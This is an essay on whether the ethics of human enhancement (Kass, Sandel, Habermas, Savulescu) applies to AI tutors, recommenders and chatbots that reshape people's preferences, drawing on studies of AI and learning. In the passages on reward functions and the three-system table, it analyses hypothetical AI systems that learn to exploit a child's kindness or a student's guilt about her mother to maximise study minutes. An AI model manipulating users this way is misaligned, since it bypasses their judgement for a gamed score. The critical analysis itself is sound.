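# What the Ethics of Human Enhancement Implies for AI That Changes People's Preferences and Capacities

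## What is the enhancement debate, and why compare AI with it?

Human enhancement is the use of technology to improve people who are not ill, for instance by sharpening their memory, lifting their mood or lengthening their lives. Philosophers and doctors have argued for several decades over whether it is right. They have mostly discussed drugs, surgery and genetic technologies, and they have argued hardest about parents choosing their children's traits. AI systems now teach people, advise them and do some of their mental work, so they may also change what people can do and what they want. How much of the enhancement debate applies to these systems depends on how similar their use is to enhancement.

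Suppose a couple want a patient child. In one case, they go to a fertility clinic, where doctors create and test several embryos, and the couple choose one with a gene for patience. (This is a simplification, since many genes and other factors shape such a trait.) In the other case, they have a child in the ordinary way and, when she is four, give her an AI tutor that talks with her and adapts its lessons to her answers. It sets puzzles that take a little longer each week, withholds the reward until she finishes, and suggests things to do while she waits. At ten, the child is equally patient in both cases. Many people feel that choosing the embryo is a graver act than using the tutor, but find it hard to say why.

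Neither half of the story is far-fetched. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu (2009), in *Human Liberation*, lists patience among the "all purpose goods", traits that help a person whatever their plan of life. He relies on experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who in the 1960s left four-year-olds alone with a marshmallow and promised them two if they could hold off eating it. A decade later, Savulescu reports, the children who had been better at waiting had more friends and did better at school. This is a correlation, and a stable home could produce both the patience and the good marks. But people have drawn practical conclusions from it about both education and genetic selection. Practical Ethics' *Self control matters but to what extent can it be taught* (2009) discusses a report by the think-tank Demos, which wanted schools to teach self-control, particularly to children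 from deprived backgrounds. Another Practical Ethics post argues that anyone who thinks parents should select the embryos most likely to have good lives has a reason to select for the ability to wait. It adds that waiting helps only if the child can trust the offer of a second marshmallow, and that in an unstable home the impulsive child may be the one who gets to eat.

### Treatment and enhancement

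An enhancement is an intervention that improves a person's functioning beyond what health requires, or gives a capacity people normally lack. A treatment restores or maintains health. These definitions don't divide technologies into two separate groups.

Growth hormone shows why. Since the 1980s doctors have given it to children whose bodies make too little of it, but it also makes healthy children taller. The same drug is a treatment for a child with the deficiency and an enhancement for a child who merely has short parents. The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, reports that by 1996 children with no medical problem accounted for 40 percent of prescriptions. The manufacturer Eli Lilly later persuaded the US regulator to approve the hormone for healthy children whose projected adult height put them in the bottom one percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia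 of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) makes the general point that there are no enhancement technologies, only enhancement uses. Likewise, the patience tutor might be a treatment for a child with an attention disorder and an enhancement for a classmate without one.

People on both sides of the debate doubt that the line between treatment and enhancement matters morally. In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache imagine people whose healthy levels of mental ability differ widely. On the IQ scale, where the average is 100, raising a healthy person from 70 to 85 would be an enhancement, while returning someone from 115 to a healthy level of 130 would be a treatment. They argue that it is hard to see why the treatment should be more welcome. Leon Kass, a critic of enhancement, also calls the distinction inadequate in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, published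 in The New Atlantis. He asks whether "enhancement" means "more" or "better", and whether a sharper memory and the selective erasure of memories could both qualify. He thinks we should ask which uses of the technology are good. Health insurers still need the distinction because they pay for treatment and not for enhancement, but it doesn't settle whether either couple did wrong.

The definition above doesn't mention biology, but most writers on the subject reserve "enhancement" for biomedical means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. On that usage, the first couple enhanced their child, while the second had theirs taught. Applying the word to AI therefore extends its usual meaning, and that extension needs a defense.

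There is a decent case for looking beyond medical methods. The German bioethics centre DRZE points out in *Enhancement* that if the question is how far people should go in optimising themselves, training programmes, meditation and coffee belong in the discussion too. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, define enhancement by "technological interventions" of any kind, and they describe a product that already falls between medical and non-medical methods. The company BrainCo makes a headband that records electrical activity in the brain and gives teachers a reading of each pupil's attention. BrainCo claims that the data can be used in games that train concentration, though others have questioned this. Some Chinese schools have tried the headband. It is close to the patience tutor with a sensor attached, and it would be odd if its ethics depended entirely on the sensor.

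Sandel, a critic of enhancement, gives another reason for the comparison. He argues that hiring private tutors and coaches for one's children is morally closer to genetically improving them than it seems, which makes him more suspicious of the coaching. Kass's account of education weighs against the comparison. He says education works through speech and deeds that a learner can understand, whereas a drug acts on someone who plays no part in the change. If that difference is decisive, and an AI tutor works as a teacher does, then much of the case against enhancement doesn't apply to the tutor.

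Once the term "enhancement" is extended to include piano lessons, calling something an enhancement no longer implies that anything is wrong with it. So calling an AI tutor an enhancement doesn't show that the old objections apply to it. Each objection has to be tested separately against the new means, and some will apply better than others.

### The critics, the defenders and the people in between

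The enhancement debate has an ugly precursor in eugenics. In the early twentieth century, the eugenics movement tried to breed better people by controlling who had children. Governments sterilised and segregated the poor and the weak, and the Nazis took up the same ideas. Anyone who now proposes to improve people through their genes has to explain how their proposal differs from eugenics.

The usual answer is that parents would decide and the state would keep out. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, imagined a "genetic supermarket" with no central plan for what people should become. Nicholas Agar called his own view "liberal eugenics" and said that state neutrality was what distinguished it. Sandel replies by comparing two sperm banks. Robert Graham, a philanthropist, opened one in 1980 to improve the human stock, and hoped to fill it with the sperm of Nobel laureates. The other, California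 Cryobank, has no such mission and supplies what its customers ask for, which is donors six feet tall with blond hair, dimples and a college degree. Sandel thinks that anyone troubled by the first bank should be equally troubled by the second. In *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, Robert Sparrow (2011) raised a similar doubt about two of enhancement's best-known defenders, arguing that their eugenics is not so different from the old kind.

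The critics have different concerns. Kass worries that people cannot truly own changes that happen to them in ways they cannot understand. Sandel objects to the wish to master what we ought to accept as a gift, above all our children. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) argues in *The Future of Human Nature* that a child can contest her upbringing but not a genetic programme, so a child with such a programme may be unable to see herself as the undivided author of her own life.

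Among the defenders, John Harris goes furthest. In *Getting better all the time*, he holds that people have a moral duty to use genetic technology to make people healthier, cleverer and longer-lived. Savulescu worries about how biology limits what people can do with their lives, and Sparrow reports that Savulescu also believes in an obligation to have the best children possible. Allen Buchanan and three co-authors care most about justice. They argue that genetic improvement may be not only acceptable but required if society shares the benefits and burdens fairly. Bostrom wants people to be free to improve their capacities beyond the levels that evolution happened to produce.

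Agar defended liberal eugenics in 2004, but by 2013, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was warning that enhancement can alienate people from themselves and their communities. Erik Parens, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, has spent much of his career trying to get the two sides to listen to each other. As The Hastings Center's *Shaping Our Selves* (2014) summarises his view, the enthusiasts see human beings as "creators" whose job is to transform themselves, while the critics see them as "creatures" whose job is to affirm what they are. Both sides care about authenticity, or being true to oneself, but disagree about what the self is. Parens had already written in *Authenticity and Ambivalence* (2005) that the differences between the sides are "easily overblown".

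He may be right about the ideals, but the two views still differ widely in practice. Habermas would allow genetic intervention only to prevent extreme evils, where he thinks the future child's consent could be presumed, and a lack of patience is not an extreme evil. On Savulescu's view, the couple at the clinic may have done what they should.

### Three things AI does to people

The tutor does more than a gene for patience, which works without anyone's input and doesn't change what it does. Like most AI systems people use, the tutor may be doing three distinct things.

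The tablet teaches the girl to wait. If the lessons work, she can wait even when the tablet is off, and the ability is hers in the same way that being able to read is.

The tutor also steers her choices. It selects the next puzzle and controls whether "one more" appears on the screen before "stop". She may spend an extra ten minutes on puzzles this evening without learning anything about waiting.

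The AI also does part of the child's thinking. It can break a long task into short ones, keep track of where she was and remind her to come back. She can then finish projects that once required a patient child, even though she is no more patient than before. Erler and Müller give examples from adult life: voice assistants that help pick a restaurant, software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis, and automated financial advisers. They use the wider term "augmentation" for better decisions or mental performance with the help of AI, whether or not the person's own abilities improve. How much of this should count as enhancement is a separate dispute.

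The objections to enhancement do not apply equally to AI that teaches, AI that steers, and AI that does the thinking. The worry about becoming a different person applies most when the system teaches, because the change stays with the child. Steering raises questions about freedom. When the system does the thinking, people are more likely to ask who deserves the credit, or what happens when the system is unavailable. One product can do all three within a minute, so a single verdict on AI, like a single verdict on drugs, would not be very useful.

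Unlike the gene, the tutor belongs to a company, which can change it after the parents have chosen it. Erler and Müller warn that the maker of an AI adviser could program it to push users towards choices that suit the maker or its business partners.

### Wanting, steering and keeping score

A preference is a person's ranking of some options or outcomes above others. People can also have preferences about what to want, as when a smoker would prefer not to crave cigarettes. Patience is on the border between what a person can do and what a person prefers, as a child's choice between one marshmallow now and two later shows. If one now is worth 1 to her and each one promised for later is worth *d*, the two are worth 2*d*, so she waits if *d* is above one half. A child with a *d* of 0.4 eats at once because two later are worth only 0.8 to her, while a child with a *d* of 0.6 waits because they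 are worth 1.2.

On this description, if either couple turns a 0.4 into a 0.6, they have changed what their daughter wants. Savulescu would say that the girl wanted two marshmallows all along and her parents removed an obstacle. For him, a person is free to do something when she rationally desires it and nothing stands in the way, and poor impulse control counts as an obstacle. The girl's behaviour fits both descriptions, but which one a person believes makes a large difference to whether they think the parents freed her or meddled with her.

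Autonomy is a person's ability to form, examine and act on aims that are their own. It is compatible with a good deal of influence, including being raised by parents. A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any or greatly altering incentives. For example, the tutor might show "keep going" as a large green button and "stop" as a small grey one. Manipulation exploits or bypasses a person's judgement instead of engaging it. The tutor would be manipulating the girl if it showed a cartoon fox that weeps whenever she reaches for the "stop" button, because this exploits her kindness instead of giving her a reason to continue. Many real cases fall between these two examples.

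The tutor could come to use the weeping fox without anyone intending it. Developers often train AI systems with a reward function, a numerical score of actions and outcomes that the system learns to maximise. Suppose the designers want the girl to learn patience and give the tutor one point for every minute she stays at her puzzle. If the fox lengthens an average session from 20 minutes to 30, the score rises by half, and training will reinforce the use of the fox, although the girl may have learned only not to upset it.

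Closing gaps of that sort is part of alignment, the work of making an AI system act as people want or value. Accounts of alignment differ over which wants or values count, but a natural first idea is to ask the people concerned. The designers could train the tutor on the girl's own ratings of her lessons instead of on minutes. The comparison with genes fits less well here. Kass remarks that new techniques "can produce desires where none existed before", and the patience gene does change what the child will want, but no one proposed to let her later wants direct the gene. The tutor, by contrast, would follow the girl's ratings while helping to form the taste behind them. If she gives it full marks at age ten, it may have served her well, or it may have taught her to like what it does.

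The story of the two couples raises two questions. Which objections to enhancement still hold when the means is an AI system rather than a gene or a drug? And can people's preferences guide a system that changes those preferences?

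## Does it matter that AI works through words and choices, not genes or drugs?

The patience gene affects the child before she can speak, while the patience tutor affects her by talking to her. Many critics of enhancement think this difference is very important, so it matters whether an AI system on a screen is more like a teacher or a pill.

### Kass's test

Kass (2003) gives a careful version of the argument. He rejects the popular claim that enhancement is wrong because it is artificial, noting that people have used artificial means to improve their lives since they first sewed clothes, and that nobody objects to such means in surgery. He is also not much persuaded that enhancement is cheating, because a neurosurgeon who takes a drug to steady her hand still performs the operation herself.

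He is concerned with whether a person can follow how a change in herself comes about. Someone who practises facing what frightens her can see why the practice might make her braver. For this reason he contrasts drugs with education, which ordinarily works "by speech or symbolic deeds". He groups even praise and blame, reward and punishment, with education, because teacher and pupil both understand what the reward is for. Someone who takes a drug is passive and feels its effect without understanding it in human terms. If a friend's arrival cheers her up, her mood makes sense as a response to the friend, but cheerfulness from a pill isn't a response to anything.

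Kass distinguishes a scientific account of a mechanism from an experience that makes sense to the person having it. He would not be satisfied if a chemist told someone exactly how the pill she takes works. By the same reasoning, a diagram of a recommendation algorithm would not make the algorithm's influence intelligible in the way he cares about.

The obvious reply is that adults choose whether to take enhancement drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version of this reply to the philosopher Frances Kamm: someone who chooses an enhancement after deliberation has used the ordinary tools of self-improvement, so it is unclear why the result should count as passive. Kamm's *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006) responds to Sandel, not Kass, but the point about choice is a problem for Kass too.

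Kass says that choosing to drink doesn't make the drinker the agent of what the alcohol then does to him, even if the law rightly holds him responsible. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* makes a similar argument about drugs and devices that alter moral emotions. It argues that if a technique works on attitudes and bypasses reasoning, the person remains a passive recipient even when she has agreed to it.

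Both sides seem to be right about different things. Deliberating beforehand makes the person answerable for the change, but it doesn't make the change easier to follow while it happens. How much the earlier deliberation matters depends on how well she knew what she was choosing. Someone who takes a caffeine pill knows roughly what she will get, and tomorrow's pill will be the same. But someone who signs up for a chatbot agrees once to a system that will tell her something different every evening and that its maker can retrain next month. Kamm's reply is therefore a weaker defense of the chatbot than of the pill, which one would not expect if words were the safer means.

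Kass briefly considered information technology in a piece published three years before Facebook introduced its News Feed. He granted that the telephone and the Internet had changed how people deal with one another, and not always for the better. But he thought that as long as a technology isn't written directly into our bodies and minds, we can in principle see it working on us and walk away.

### Inside or outside the head

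Other writers have tried to define the line between acceptable and suspect means more exactly. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, treat that article as seminal for the idea that the law should protect minds much as it protects bodies. Bublitz and Merkel distinguish between indirect and direct interventions. An indirect intervention, such as an argument or an advertisement, works through the person's own mental processes. A direct one, such as a drug or an electric current, bypasses them. They hold that people have less control over the states that direct interventions produce, and that these states reflect less of who the person is. They would still permit direct interventions, within limits, with the person's informed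 consent.

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the distinction. Under his parity principle, internal and external ways of altering a mind should be treated alike unless someone can find an ethically relevant difference between them. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, a talk defending the principle against Bublitz and Merkel, Levy argues that what matters is how an intervention affects the agent. Part of his case rests on the extended mind thesis, the claim that mental states can reach beyond the skull. For example, a notebook someone relies on to remember things may literally be part of her memory. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy argues that if the thesis is true, an intervention in the brain can't be especially troubling just because it is internal.

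The thesis about notebooks is hard to accept. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of parity that depends on it and heavily modifies a weaker version that doesn't. But even without that thesis, anyone who thinks a drug is worse than a lecture with the same result still has to answer Levy's challenge and say what makes it worse.

Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, argue that the difference lies in how much the person takes part. They place interventions on a continuum from passive to active. Deep brain stimulation is at the passive end because electrodes implanted in the brain deliver a current while the patient does nothing. Neurofeedback, where people watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to alter it, is somewhere in the middle. Talking therapy is at the active end because it fails unless the client works at it.

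Focquaert and Schermer give two reasons for preferring more active interventions, which need the person's effort, to more passive ones. First, a woman in therapy for her temper may notice that she is also becoming less spontaneous, and because the change is slow and needs her effort, she can stop or keep only part of it. Second, a person may not notice a passive change at all. In a case they describe, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became euphoric after doctors implanted a stimulator. He took out several mortgages to buy houses and flatly denied that he had changed. When the doctors turned the stimulator off, his physical symptoms came back, and he admitted that his judgement had been impaired.

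Bublitz, commenting on Focquaert and Schermer's paper, liked the conclusion but doubted that effort was the right measure. He imagined a state screening a film about Yezidi refugees that changes many viewers' minds about immigration while they sit and watch. Someone who takes LSD may spend hours examining her altered perceptions and asking what they mean. Judged by effort, the drug would rank above the film. Similarly, a patient who controls his own brain stimulator is passive, yet he decides what happens to him and can undo it in minutes, which nobody can do with a course of psychotherapy. Bublitz concluded that activity is a rough proxy for control. Focquaert and Schermer agreed with most of this in their reply. They also gave up any suggestion that some interventions target the mind and others the brain, since every change in one is a change in the other.

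AI poses a difficulty for every position in this debate. Some AI systems act directly on the brain, or may soon. Erler and Müller compare a headset that raises concentration by stimulating the brain with one that only alerts the wearer when her attention drifts, and they count both as augmentation. But most AI works through a screen or a loudspeaker. Bublitz proposes to define indirect interventions as stimuli that arrive through the senses. Nearly everything a chatbot does is indirect by that definition, and his account implies that people have more control over its effects than over a drug's. One of his reasons is that evolution shaped the brain to handle sensory stimuli. That reason is less reassuring when the stimuli come from a system that has tried thousands of sentences on millions of people and kept the ones they failed to resist than when they come from a neighbour.

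The parity principle seems wrong if only immediate outcomes count. Two chatbots might leave a student with the same belief and the same timetable, one by showing her test results and the other by playing on her guilt. Judged by those outcomes alone, the two methods are on a par. Levy could reply that they affect her differently, because a belief that rests on test results will change when the results do, and one that rests on guilt may not. That is a good reply, but it means we can't call two methods equivalent until we have compared how they affect a person's later thinking. Focquaert and Schermer quote the law professor Hank Greely, who sees no qualitative difference between changing a criminal's brain with drugs or surgery and changing it through punishment or therapy. To defend this view, Greely would have to show that both routes leave the person equally able to reconsider.

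### From the canteen to the feed

People were influencing each other through the senses, without giving reasons, long before chatbots. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how the layout of a canteen affects what people eat. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein's main defence of nudging is that something has to go at eye level, so the canteen's manager can't avoid influencing people and may as well do it for their good. They add that people should only use nudges they would be willing to defend in public.

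Nudges fit Kass's test badly. No one has given the customer a reason to take the apple, and she may never connect her choice with the apple's place on the shelf. Still, she can see the whole counter, the next customer sees the same one, and either of them can point to the arrangement if they want to complain.

Software removes those safeguards. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for nudges that run on large amounts of personal data. The system arranges a search page or news feed for each user, records what she does, and rearranges it based on her behaviour and everyone else's. Thaler and Sunstein's defence only partly applies here. Some item has to come first in a feed, but the choice of item doesn't have to depend on what the system has learned about the hour at which this user gives in. Yeung also doubted that asking users to read a notice and click "agree"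 could make the practice legitimate, for much the same reason that Kamm's reply about choice is weaker for chatbots than for pills.

The account of manipulation that Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give in *Online Manipulation* (2019) would often apply to hypernudges. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by what the target knows. A persuader offers you reasons openly. Someone who coerces you leaves you no acceptable alternative, and you know it. A manipulator influences your decision covertly, and online manipulation does this by using information technology to find and exploit weaknesses in how you decide. A feed that detects when its user is tired and exploits it fits this description well.

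Secrecy seems to be the usual way of getting round someone's judgement, but not an essential part of it. The child using the patience tutor, for example, can see the weeping fox clearly. The fox's purpose may be hidden, but plenty of guilt trips work on people who know exactly what is going on, and it would be odd if seeing through one turned it into honest persuasion.

Two recent accounts put reasons at the centre instead. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* argues for a right to form one's attitudes in the light of reasons. That right counts against neurosurgery without consent, subliminal messages, and any advertisement or nudge that gives no reasons. Applied strictly, it would also count against the canteen's apple and much ordinary charm. Douglas makes a narrower claim in *Protecting Minds* (2026). He thinks people have a right against some of the ways of altering their minds that work through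 processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the change. Tampering with a brain without consent is the plainest case, but he also includes subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, which keep players paying by conditioning them with rewards. A loot box reaches the player entirely through her eyes and ears, so Douglas's distinction does not match the one that Bublitz and Merkel drew.

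### One student, three systems

Suppose a seventeen-year-old student has a chemistry exam in a month and studies four hours a week. Three different AI systems could each get her to study six.

An AI tutor gives a student a practice paper, and she scores 9 out of 20 on acids and bases. It shows her the questions she got wrong and suggests two more hours of study a week. When she objects that her exam doesn't cover buffer solutions, it checks the syllabus and moves that time to another topic.

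The owner of a video app has set its recommender, the software that chooses the next clip, to increase study time. The recommender has detected that one user rarely closes the app after nine in the evening, so at nine it puts chemistry clips ahead of music, and each clip plays automatically.

The third system is a chatbot she has been confiding in since the spring, whose maker has set it the same target. It can tell her about her poor mark, which adds 20 minutes to her evening's work, or that most of her class has already started revising, which adds 35. It can also remind her how much her mother has given up for her, which adds 50. If its maker rewards it for minutes of study, it will learn to remind her of her mother's sacrifices.

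| | Tutor | Recommender | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she see the influence? | Yes, the advice and the marks behind it | She sees the clips but not the ranking | She sees every word, but not the target or the messages it passed over |
| Can she understand it? | Yes, a low mark is a reason to study | Barely | The sentence, but not why it came up tonight |
| Can she answer it? | Yes, and a good objection changes the plan | Only by watching or skipping | Yes, but her answer mostly helps it choose the next message |
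| Can she resist it? | She can ignore the advice | She can close the app, at the hour when she is least likely to | With difficulty, since refusing feels like letting her mother down |

The chatbot superficially resembles a teacher more than the recommender does, because it speaks in sentences she can understand and she can talk back. It passes Kass's test as he worded it, but its influence may be the hardest of the three to get rid of.

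The chatbot goes wrong because what it says depends on what moves the student and hardly at all on whether she has reason to be moved. Good teachers also choose words for their effect, but they change what they say when the facts change. Suppose the student had scored 19 out of 20. The tutor would suggest less work on acids and bases, and so would a decent teacher, however persuasive. The chatbot would go on talking about her mother, because that sentence would still add 50 minutes.

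The case is harder if this student happens to respond best to plain facts. The chatbot then tells her about her mark, which is true and relevant, and she changes her plans because of it. On Douglas's account, the chatbot has probably not interfered with her mind, since her own thinking responded to a reason. But she was lucky that facts worked on her, and the next student will hear about his mother. Even with her, the chatbot isn't rewarded for mentioning that she slept five hours last night, which is a reason to stop. Each message she gets is acceptable, and the fault lies in what the chatbot's makers rewarded.

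A student may also be unable to tell whether an AI tutor is right. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, note that people who use AI to make decisions usually have no access to the reasons behind an output and few signs that it has gone wrong. They contrast this with a radiologist, who can see that a patient isn't holding his breath and pause the scan. A student whose tutor has marked a correct answer as wrong may see nothing amiss. Erler and Müller want AI advisers always to give a detailed justification for their recommendations, which would help if that justification is what actually produced the advice. But the tutor's explanation is another output of the same system, so the student is better placed when she can check the marks against the textbook.

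Consent can also change the verdict on the chatbot, if it is specific enough. Suppose the student knows she puts things off and asks the chatbot to mention her mother whenever she does. The sentence and the 50 minutes are the same, but she now resembles Bublitz's patient with his hand on the controls, because she knows what is coming and why, and can stop it. Kamm's reply works in this case, but not for a student who only agreed to "personalised support" in the spring.

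### Which objections are left

Kass himself refuted the complaint that enhancement is artificial. Bublitz refuted the idea that acting on the brain is worse than acting on the mind, which wouldn't have counted against the recommender anyway, because it acts on the mind. Passivity remains a fair objection to designing clips to play automatically, but it doesn't apply to a tutor that makes its pupil do the work.

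Kass's demand for intelligibility holds up better, though it needs rewording. He asked whether a person can grasp the meaning of what acts on her. With AI she usually can, so we should also ask whether she could learn why the system picked this message for her, and whether she would accept that as a good reason. The tutor can pass that test, but the chatbot that has learned to mention her mother fails it. Kass's exemption for technologies we can walk away from needs revising too, because a company can train a system to keep people from walking away. Habermas's contrast between upbringing and genes relies on a similar exemption, for whatever reaches a child through communication.

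How much this matters in practice depends partly on how strongly AI can sway people, which is a question for experiments. But one objection to AI as a means doesn't really apply to drugs, which is that AI can learn from a person's resistance and change its approach. When the student closes the video app at ten past nine, the recommender records the time and the clip that was playing, and it can use that information to try something different the next day.

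## Do AI tutors and assistants improve people or only their results?

Someone who never learned long multiplication can use a calculator to get the right answer to 47 × 386 without getting any better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller use the calculator to distinguish mere tools from enhancements, which change how a person functions. They accept that the AI advisers of the near future may resemble the calculator, so they prefer the term "augmentation", which covers both tools and enhancements.

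An AI tutor improves a pupil if it leaves her better at fractions, but a chatbot that fills in her worksheet for her improves only the worksheet. The finished worksheet may look the same either way, so her teacher can't tell from it which happened.

A famous case of borrowed ability is the March 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Aja Huang, a DeepMind engineer and good amateur player, sat across the board from Lee and placed the stones where the program's moves appeared on his screen. Someone who couldn't see the screen would have taken Huang for the strongest player alive, but carrying out the program's moves didn't make him better than Lee.

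One view of such cases is that AI makes it far easier to act as if one were more intelligent than to become so. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay is in Huang's position. She behaves like someone who understands the subject, though her understanding may not have changed at all. People who hold this view can grant that the AI has enhanced her in a loose sense, since she gets better results, but they point out that we stop praising her once we learn where the essay came from. (Whether assisted work can still be one's own achievement is a further question.)

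The view fits the essay better than it fits many other uses. Gordon (2024), in *Human Enhancement and Augmented Reality*, imagines a heart surgeon whose glasses display the patient's vital signs and medical history over the heart as she looks at it. She spots the risk of a complication more easily than she would by looking back and forth between the monitor and the notes. An amateur in the same glasses probably wouldn't spot it at all, whereas Huang's screen would have worked for anyone who could place a stone. So the surgeon's own ability still explains most of her success.

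### Could a chatbot be part of someone's mind?

The extended mind thesis, which Levy used to challenge the distinction between brain and environment, also challenges the distinction between person and tool. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because it does the job that memory does in the head. By the same reasoning, a letting agent who writes all her letters with a chatbot may have become a better writer, because the writer now includes the chatbot.

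In Erler and Müller's summary, Clark counts a resource as part of a person's mind only if it is reliably available and regularly used, she accepts what it provides more or less automatically, and she can access it easily when she needs it.

The letting agent's chatbot does fairly well on availability, since it is on her phone and she uses it every day. But she can't use it during an outage, and the company that runs it can replace the underlying model overnight, whereas Otto's notebook keeps what he wrote in it from one day to the next.

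Automatic acceptance causes more trouble. If the agent sends drafts unread, she meets Clark's condition, but sooner or later she'll tell a tenant something false about his deposit. If she reads each draft critically, as she should, she is treating the chatbot like a junior colleague, and nobody thinks the colleague is part of her mind. Otto escapes this dilemma because he accepted each address when he wrote it down, whereas the chatbot's sentences are new to the agent every time.

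Ease of access is the simplest condition to meet, because she can type a question and get an answer in seconds if she knows what to ask. So the chatbot comes close to meeting all three conditions, but only for a user who is careless with it.

Chalmers himself has doubted that ChatGPT extends its users' minds, because it works too independently of them. The philosopher Karina Vold draws a similar line. She and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo use the term "AI extenders" for AI tools that work closely with a person's own thinking. They place these extenders on a continuum between systems that run apart from the user and skills the user has learned so well that she no longer needs the tool. A program that suggests a better word while a user drafts a letter might count as an extender. A program that writes the whole letter from a five-word request looks more like AlphaGo, which chose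 the moves while a person placed the stones.

J. Adam Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, adds Duncan Pritchard's condition that the person must have good reason to think the resource reliable. The philosopher Keith Lehrer's character Mr. Truetemp shows why this condition is needed. Someone has put a thermometer in his head without his knowledge, and it causes him to form correct beliefs about the temperature. He deserves little credit for these beliefs, because he has no idea why they keep turning out right. He could deserve credit for them if he found out about the thermometer and checked it.

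Carter then discusses Michael Lynch's story about a society that looks everything up through brain implants. After several generations, a disaster destroys the network, and losing it feels to people like going blind. Carter thinks there was a problem even while the implants worked, because people had let their other ways of finding things out wither and could check the implants only by consulting them. If they had kept up those other methods, they could have depended heavily on the implants and still directed their own thinking.

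This makes it harder to answer worries about lost skills by appealing to the extended mind. The letting agent can count the chatbot's letters as products of her own mind only if she can judge them without its help, and to do that she has to keep much of the skill that the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The removal test

Lynch's disaster suggests a practical test of whether AI has improved a person or only her results, which is to take the AI away and see what she can do.

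Suppose a pupil can solve 10 out of 20 problems in September. With a chatbot she solves 16. In December she solves 12 without it, while classmates who started level with her and never had a chatbot solve 13. The chatbot raised her results by 6, and she can now solve 2 more problems alone, but she would probably have solved 1 more if she had never used it. A teacher who compared only her September and December scores would conclude that the chatbot had helped her learn. A good experiment therefore needs a control group as well as a test without AI, and preferably a delay before the test, because people forget.

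Defenders of the extended mind will say that this test is unfair. Clark and Chalmers expect performance to fall when someone removes the external part of a mind, just as it would if a surgeon removed part of the brain. We also don't say that glasses have damaged a woman's sight because she can't read without them. The objection is fair for the drop from 16 to 12, but it doesn't explain the gap between 12 and 13, which is between two unaided people, one of whom has learned less.

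### What happens to learners

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran something close to this test with nearly a thousand pupils in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. A control group practised without AI. During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group 127 percent higher. All three groups then sat an exam without AI. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, but the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower.

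An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch". *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that GPT Tutor's safeguards reduced the harm, but that this isn't evidence that pupils learned more than they would have without AI. Their practice scores improved enormously, yet they ended up roughly level with their classmates.

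In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues (2025) report a better result from Harvard, where they studied 194 physics undergraduates over two weeks in the autumn of 2023. Each student learned one topic, surface tension or fluid flow, from a purpose-built AI tutor and the other in class. The classes were a demanding comparison, because experienced instructors taught them and had the students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. According to the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. However, the researchers measured learning straight after the lessons, so the trial gives little evidence of what students still knew a month later.

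Larger trials followed in 2026. *StudentBench* randomly assigned 2,383 students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and tested them on material from the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, British pupils revising for GCSE science exams averaged 13.95 marks if they had an AI tutor called Medly and 11.39 if they revised as usual. But nearly a third of the pupils never took the final test, and the control group had more dropouts, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

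The best evidence of a lasting gain comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students could use AI in only half of the computer labs. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students from the AI labs scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. On a surprise second test a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead.

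That second gap is less certain, since chance alone would produce one as large about one time in fifteen, but it is consistent with the wider literature. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). They also cite a median of 0.10 across educational interventions.

How the students used the AI seems to have mattered a good deal. Most had asked it to explain things, and a week later they still scored above the control group on the test. A few had it do the writing. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but this very large advantage had disappeared when they wrote without AI a week later. There were only a handful of these students, and because they chose to work that way, they may have been less interested from the start. Experiments that randomly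 select which learners to steer are more informative. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some users of an AI tool towards doing more of the thinking themselves. In four of them, those learners later scored higher, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

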